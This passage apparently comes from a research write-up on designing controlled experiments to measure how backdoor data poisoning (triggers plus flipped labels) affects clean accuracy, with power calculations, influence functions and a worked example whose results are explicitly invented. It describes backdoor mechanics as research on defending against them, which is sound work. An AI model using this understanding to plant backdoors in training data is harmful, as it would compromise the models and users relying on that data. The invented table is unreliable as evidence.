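The difference in clean accuracy between the removal and untouched conditions measures the effect of losing 2,500 useful examples. The difference between flipped labels and removal measures the harm that wrong labels do beyond making those examples useless. The difference between trigger only and untouched measures the effect of the pattern by itself, which could, for instance, hide a corner of the picture.

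Full poisoning minus flipped labels shows what the trigger does once the labels are wrong. In the linear theory of Flynn and colleagues, full poisoning at a trigger strength of zero is the same as flipped labels. As the trigger gets very strong, logistic regression with plenty of data approaches the removal arm. These two arms therefore provide a scale for how well a trigger shields a model from wrong labels:

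$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{flipped}}}{A_{\text{removal}}-A_{\text{flipped}}},$$

where each $A$ is the mean clean accuracy of an arm. A recovery of 0 means that the trigger doesn't help, and 1 means that the wrong labels do no harm beyond the lost examples.

The random-label arm tests whether the trigger has to predict a particular class. A network can learn to be unsure about triggered images, but it can fit their random labels only by memorising them one by one. If clean accuracy is much lower with random labels than with full poisoning, the shielding probably depends on an easy link between the trigger and one class. The comparison is imperfect because full poisoning also enlarges the target class from 5,000 to 7,500 images, while random labels leave the classes nearly equal. A seventh arm, with the same random labels but no trigger, would settle whether the trigger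 has to predict a particular class.

A clean-label attack needs a separate arm because it puts the trigger only on images of the target class, where the trigger can become a shortcut. Poisoning 2,500 images would put the trigger on half of that class. In the trigger-only arm, the pattern is spread over nine classes and barely predicts the label. Testing with matched and mismatched patterns can then show whether a network relies on the shortcut.

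### What each cause predicts

The table gives the clean accuracy that each cause, acting alone, would produce relative to the untouched arm.

| Proposed cause | Removal | Flipped labels | Trigger only | Random labels | Full poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer useful examples | Lower | As in removal | Same | As in removal | As in removal |
| Wrong labels, no shielding | Same | Lower | Same | Lower | As with flipped labels |
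| Wrong labels, strong trigger shields | Same | Lower | Same | Lower than full poisoning | Same |
| Trigger detector disturbs other features | Same | Same | Little change | Little change | Lower |
| Clean inputs set off the backdoor | Same | Same | Same | Little change | Lower, with extra errors in the target class |
| Target class looks more common | Almost same | Target class higher, others lower | Same | Almost same | As with flipped labels |
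| Patch acts as augmentation | Same | Same | Higher | Higher than without the patch | Higher than flipped labels |
| Label noise acts as regularisation | Same | Higher | Same | Higher | Same or higher |

Several causes probably act together in a real experiment. Shielding and augmentation, for example, both put full poisoning above flipped labels, but only augmentation also raises the trigger-only arm. The untouched, flipped-label, trigger-only and full-poisoning arms cover every combination of right or wrong labels with or without a trigger, so they allow a direct check:

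$$(A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{flipped}})-(A_{\text{trigger only}}-A_{\text{untouched}}).$$

A positive value means that the trigger helps more when the labels are wrong than when they are right, as shielding predicts.

If full poisoning is less accurate than removal, clean inputs that resemble the trigger may be setting off the backdoor. When the trigger is a patch in a fixed corner, the experimenter can cover that corner with plain grey in all the clean test images and retest the same networks. The gap should shrink if the contents of the corner were causing it. This test can miss a detector that responds to similar patterns elsewhere in the image.

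### Studies that ran several arms

No published study seems to have run all six arms. The ResNet-18 experiment in Flynn and colleagues' *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* comes closest in one respect, because its trigger strengths start at zero and connect the flipped-label arm to full poisoning. Li and Liu's mixing weights connect the same two arms. Flynn and colleagues' experiment doesn't include a removal arm, which would show how close the strongest triggers come to full recovery.

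Other studies compare full poisoning with poisoning that keeps the correct labels. *Going In Style* trained unpoisoned, clean-label and dirty-label speech networks. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) covers the same three kinds of training on four image datasets, with dirty-label poison rates from 1 to 10% and a clean-label rate of 10%. Khaddaj and colleagues also used both kinds of poisoning to test their defence. In one of their clean-label attacks, they added an adversarial perturbation to each image before inserting the trigger. The perturbation damages the image's useful features, so this attack can't replace the trigger-only arm.

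Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that changing only the labels can itself be an attack. They changed 2% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, after which the trigger worked on 99.4% of test images and clean accuracy fell by 1.8%. They chose the labels by optimisation, to steer training along the path a backdoored network would take, so the result doesn't measure the harm of 1,000 ordinary labelling mistakes. It does show that a flipped-label control must copy the labels of the attack under study exactly, because the effect of wrong labels depends on which images get them as well as how many there are.

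Abad and colleagues' *SoK* had only the untouched and full-poisoning arms. It had five clean runs for each combination of network and dataset, so the standard error of any difference between the arms is at least $\sigma/\sqrt5$, or 45% of the standard deviation σ between clean runs, however many poisoned models are trained. When five arms are each compared with the same untouched arm, the most efficient plan gives the untouched arm about $\sqrt5$ times as many runs as each of the others.

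### Keeping the training the same

All arms should use the same list of seeds, and each seed should select the same images to poison in every arm. Choosing a new set of 2,500 images for each seed is better than using one fixed set, because the results then include the variation due to that choice. If the network trains on randomly cropped images, the experimenter should add the trigger after cropping, so that no crop can cut it off.

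The removal arm has fewer images, so with equal numbers of updates its networks would train on each image about 105 times instead of 100. The experimenter can keep both updates and exposure equal by using the untouched arm's batches and giving the 2,500 images zero weight in the loss, while still dividing by the full batch size. In the loss that Cinà and colleagues used, setting the poison's weight β to 0 gives the removal arm, and setting it to 1 gives full poisoning. If the network uses batch normalisation, the experimenter must also exclude the zero-weight images from the normalisation, or they will still affect the others.

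Learning rates should change after fixed numbers of updates, and any checkpoint selection should use a clean validation set. Reporting the final checkpoint as well as the selected one guards against the bias from picking the best of many. Accuracy measured after every pass shows whether one arm was still improving when training ended. If full poisoning and removal give different accuracies after 20 passes but the same accuracy after 80, the poison has slowed training without changing the final accuracy.

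### Graded tests

An experimenter who tests only one trigger strength and one poison rate can't distinguish a cause whose effect grows as these settings increase from one whose effect shrinks. The experimenter should vary trigger strength, poison rate and training-set size one at a time, and repeat the relevant control arms at each new setting.

Varying the trigger's strength requires new runs of only the full-poisoning and trigger-only arms, because the untouched, removal and flipped-label arms contain no trigger. Losing examples lowers clean accuracy by the same amount at every strength. If shielding occurs, clean accuracy should rise from the flipped-label level towards the removal level as the trigger gets stronger, possibly after a dip. The trigger's direction also matters. Flynn and colleagues held the strength at 0.5 and varied the direction, and their ResNet-18 was most vulnerable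 along directions in which the images vary little. Measuring clean accuracy in the same sweep would test whether triggers in those directions also reduce it least.

Raising the poison rate both adds wrong labels and removes clean examples, so every rate needs its own removal and flipped-label runs. A drop in clean accuracy that quadruples when the rate doubles would fit Seddik and Seddik's second-order effect. Losing clean examples should instead lower accuracy roughly in proportion to the number lost, as long as that number is small.

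Changing the training-set size tests the noise-floor explanation in particular. In the linear theory's example with 5% poison, a very strong trigger gave about 0.6 points more accuracy than plain wrong labels when the noise floor was 0.1. Four times as much data would lower the floor to about 0.025 and the gain to about 0.2 points, if the other quantities stayed the same. If the gain doesn't shrink with more data, that would count against the explanation. The experiment should vary the size once at a fixed poison rate and once with a fixed number of poisoned images, because the poison's effect on Souly and colleagues' language models depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than the rate.

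Measuring accuracy by class can reveal opposite shifts that cancel in the average, but it is noisier. With 1,000 test images per class instead of 10,000 in total, the spread between runs is about $\sqrt{10}$ times larger, or 0.47 points when overall accuracy varies by 0.15. At that spread, detecting a 0.5-point shift in one class takes about 14 runs per arm.

### How much runs differ, and how many are enough

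If runs vary with standard deviation σ, the difference between two arms with $n$ runs each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Suppose the true difference is δ. An experiment detects it in 80% of cases, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, if δ is at least $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

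With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 percentage points, this is 63 runs per arm. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

The table applies the formula to measured values of σ from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. BERT is an early language model, fine-tuned here to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training | Number of runs measured | σ (points) | Runs per arm to detect 0.1 points | Runs per arm to detect 0.3 points |
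|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 60,000 | 0.56 | 493 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 passes | 60,000 | 0.19 | 57 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.15 | 36 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, a less accurate network | 500 | 0.20 | 63 | 7 |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.10 | 16 | 2 |
| BERT, smaller version | 1,000 | 0.80 | 1,005 | 112 |
| BERT, larger version | 1,000 | 2.24 | 7,877 | 876 |

(Where the formula gives fewer than about ten runs, it is slightly too optimistic, and one or two more are necessary.)

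The full design is practical for small image networks. The 500 CIFAR-10 runs in the table took a minute each on one graphics processor, so six arms of 63 runs would take a little over six hours. The ImageNet runs took about two hours each, so six arms of 16 would take about eight days. Results from fine-tuned language models can be far noisier, so a loss of a few tenths of a point may be too small to detect.

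The spread also depends on training details that seem unrelated to poisoning. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* compares CIFAR-10 training without random image alterations to training on only a fifth of the data. Both had a mean accuracy of about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times larger without the alterations. Li and colleagues trained their undefended poisoned networks without these alterations, so a replication might need several times as many runs as the table suggests.

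A σ measured for accuracy can't be used to predict the σ of other measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds in how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's prediction. With that much variation, detecting a difference of even 10 points would take about 130 runs per arm. Experimenters who also want to compare attack success rates should therefore use pilot runs to estimate how much those rates vary.

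For problems with two classes, there is a shortcut that needs no pilot runs. If training has converged, the variance of accuracy between runs is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test images, and across 511 ways of splitting CIFAR-10 into two groups this prediction was very accurate. The formula helps with Li and Liu's airplanes and birds, where the full trigger raised clean accuracy from 86.2% to 89.1%. On 2,000 test images, the difference between two such single runs should have a standard error of about

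$$\sqrt{\frac{0.138+0.109}{4{,}000}}\approx0.79\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The 2.9-point gap is 3.7 times that. Differences between seeds alone are therefore unlikely to explain it, so this is better evidence for shielding in a deep network than a single pair of runs would normally be. But the formula leaves out variation from the choice of which images to poison, and it would not hold if those networks had not converged.

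### Comparing arms on the same images

Testing both arms on the same images cancels most of the sampling error in their difference, because an image that is hard for one arm is usually hard for the other. A measured accuracy of 95% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.22 points. If each arm were tested on a separate set of that size, the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.31 points, even with unlimited runs, which is too large to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points.

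When two single networks are compared, only the test images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If one network alone is right on $b$ of $m$ images and the other alone is right on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/m$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/m$. Two runs of the same training tend to disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images, $b+c$ is then at most about 500, and the standard error is at most about 0.22 points, compared with 0.31 if the two networks' errors were independent.

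With many runs per arm, the experimenter can calculate the share of runs in each arm that classify each image correctly, and subtract one share from the other. The squared standard error of the average difference is then about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{s^2}{m},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation across images of the true differences between the arms. Suppose that poison lowers the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points on 1% of the images and leaves the rest alone. Then $s$ is about 0.02, and the second term adds only 0.02 points of standard error when $m$ is 10,000. The test set is large enough after all, and the number of runs is the real limit. Counting 63 runs on 10,000 images as 630,000 independent results would be wrong, since the runs share their images and each image shares its runs.

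Averaging over seeds is a more reliable way to compare the arms than choosing the best seed in each. In the 64-pass CIFAR-10 runs, the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* estimates that the networks' accuracies would vary by 0.033 points on unlimited new images. Most of the measured spread of 0.15 points comes from which of the 10,000 test images each network happens to get wrong.

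Pairing runs by seed could also reduce the noise. If the accuracies of paired runs have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-\rho$. For networks trained from scratch, ρ is probably small, because tiny differences between runs make them diverge. To find when this sensitivity ends, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed the copy and then trained both on identical batches. Disturbing a single weight early in training reliably led the two networks to different solutions, but the same disturbance later did not.

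Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable in those experiments, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Pairing by seed may therefore be worthwhile for fine-tuning. It requires no extra runs, and the experimenter can estimate ρ from the results. The experimenter could also train one clean network through the unstable early phase and start every arm from that checkpoint. This might reduce the noise considerably, but it would measure the effect of poison introduced after that phase, whereas in an ordinary attack the poison is present from the first update.

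### Showing that two arms are equal

A test may find no significant difference only because it had too few runs. Suppose two arms have ten runs each with σ = 0.2, and full poisoning comes out 0.05 points lower than the untouched arm. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.24 points to a gain of 0.14. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes losses of up to 0.24 points, and a loss that large would be typical of the backdoors in Abad and colleagues' *SoK*.

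An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is too small to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin $M$ before seeing the results, then tests whether the difference is significantly above $-M$ and significantly below $+M$. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between $-M$ and $+M$. In the ten-run example that interval is −0.21 to +0.11, so the equivalence test fails with a margin of 0.1 points.

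If the arms are equal, showing it with 80% power takes about $17.1\,\sigma^2/M^2$ runs per arm, or 69 for σ = 0.2 and a margin of $M=0.1$. If the true difference is half the margin, the number rises to about 198. With a margin as wide as 5 points, roughly the range within which Das and colleagues' MMLU scores stayed, most backdoors would pass as harmless.

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5% level one of them may well look significant by chance, so it is better to name a few comparisons in advance. Dividing the 5% among four comparisons raises the number of runs needed per arm from 63 to about 90. The combined check for shielding uses four arms instead of two, which doubles its variance, so it needs twice as many runs per arm as a simple difference to detect an effect of the same size.

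### What influence functions can add

Control arms show how much accuracy 2,500 altered images cost, but not which of them did the damage or which clean images suffered. Influence functions estimate this without retraining. For a training example $z$ and a test loss $L_{\text{test}}$, the influence is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{test}}^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the training example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The gradient of $\ell(z)$ gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$ gives how far they would move, and the gradient of the test loss converts this into a change in loss.

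Cinà and colleagues connect this formula to their curves. The slope of the loss on triggered test inputs at β = 0 is the sum of the influences of all the poisoned examples on those inputs. Replacing the triggered inputs with clean ones would give the initial effect of poison on clean loss. They also found the training images that most influenced particular triggered images, and some of these carried the trigger themselves. Running the same search on a clean image that the poisoned model gets wrong could show whether mislabelled images that resemble it caused the error.

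The slope has a serious limitation for this question. At β = 0, the model has not yet put any weight on the trigger, so a poisoned example pushes against the useful features just as a plain mislabelled one would. Flynn and colleagues' formula (*When Stronger Triggers Backfire*) makes the error visible. To first order in the poison rate, the benign alignment is

$$h_\mu\approx\frac{a}{1+a}\,(1-2\varepsilon),$$

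and the trigger strength α has dropped out. With $a=b=1$ and 5% poison, this predicts an alignment of 0.450 at every strength. The exact value is 0.450 at α = 0 but 0.485 at α = 20. An estimate based on the slope would therefore miss the shielding altogether, and blame a strong trigger's examples for harm that they don't do in the finished model.

Basu and colleagues found that influence functions are fragile in deep learning and sensitive to the regularisation and the choice of test point. Cinà and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using classifiers with a single best solution, on raw pixels or on the frozen features of a pretrained network. Influence functions also estimate effects on loss rather than accuracy, and loss can rise without changing any prediction.

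Khaddaj and colleagues avoided the linear approximation by retraining on many random halves of the data, but they trained 100,000 models, about 265 times as many as the six-arm design needs. Training on half the data also halves the number of poisoned examples, which could weaken the backdoor. For the poison as a whole, the removal arm already measures the effect that influence functions approximate. Attribution is most useful for suggesting a small group of harmful examples, which the experimenter can then test by deleting them and retraining.

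### An example with invented results

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter trains 63 networks in each of the six arms, with 5% poison. The spread between runs is 0.2 points, and the attack success rate with full poisoning is 99%.

| Arm | Mean clean accuracy | Difference from untouched (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 94.00% | – |
| Removal | 93.85% | −0.15 |
| Flipped labels | 92.90% | −1.10 |
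| Trigger only | 93.98% | −0.02 |
| Random labels | 93.30% | −0.70 |
| Full poisoning | 93.70% | −0.30 |

Each difference has a standard error of about 0.036 points, so its 95% interval extends 0.07 points either way. The backdoor lowers clean accuracy by 0.30 points in total, and losing the examples accounts for 0.15 of them.

Clean accuracy in the trigger-only arm is 0.02 points lower than in the untouched arm, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to +0.04. The whole interval lies within the 0.1-point equivalence margin, so when the labels are correct, the patch neither works as augmentation nor does noticeable harm. Flipped labels lower accuracy by more than a point, which rules out a benefit from label noise at this poison rate.

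Full poisoning is 0.80 points more accurate than flipped labels alone, so the trigger recovers $0.80/0.95=84\%$ of the accuracy lost to flipped labels. It recovers much less when the labels are random, which suggests that the effect depends on the trigger's link to the target class, although the different class sizes could contribute.

This leaves a gap of 0.15 points between full poisoning and removal. Covering the trigger's corner in the clean test images only reduces the gap to 0.14, so the contents of that corner are not the cause. Doubling the trigger strength reduces the gap to 0.03, with a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.09. That fits incomplete shielding, but a stronger trigger also requires a weaker detector, so the original gap might still have come from the detector disturbing other features.

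Comparing losses on individual images helps to separate these two explanations. A gap of 0.15 points is 15 correct answers out of 10,000. The experimenter picks the 500 images where flipped labels reduced accuracy most, and another 500 that are equally difficult in the removal arm but where flipped labels reduced accuracy little. She uses half of the removal runs to choose the images and the other half to measure the gap, so that the same chance errors don't affect both. The first group contains 11 of the 15 lost answers and the second only one. Most of the remaining loss is therefore on the images that are most affected by wrong labels, which favours incomplete shielding over a disturbance from the detector.

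Comparing only the untouched and full-poisoning arms would have shown the same loss of 0.30 points. Lost examples, unshielded labels, a disruptive detector or accidental activation could each have explained it.
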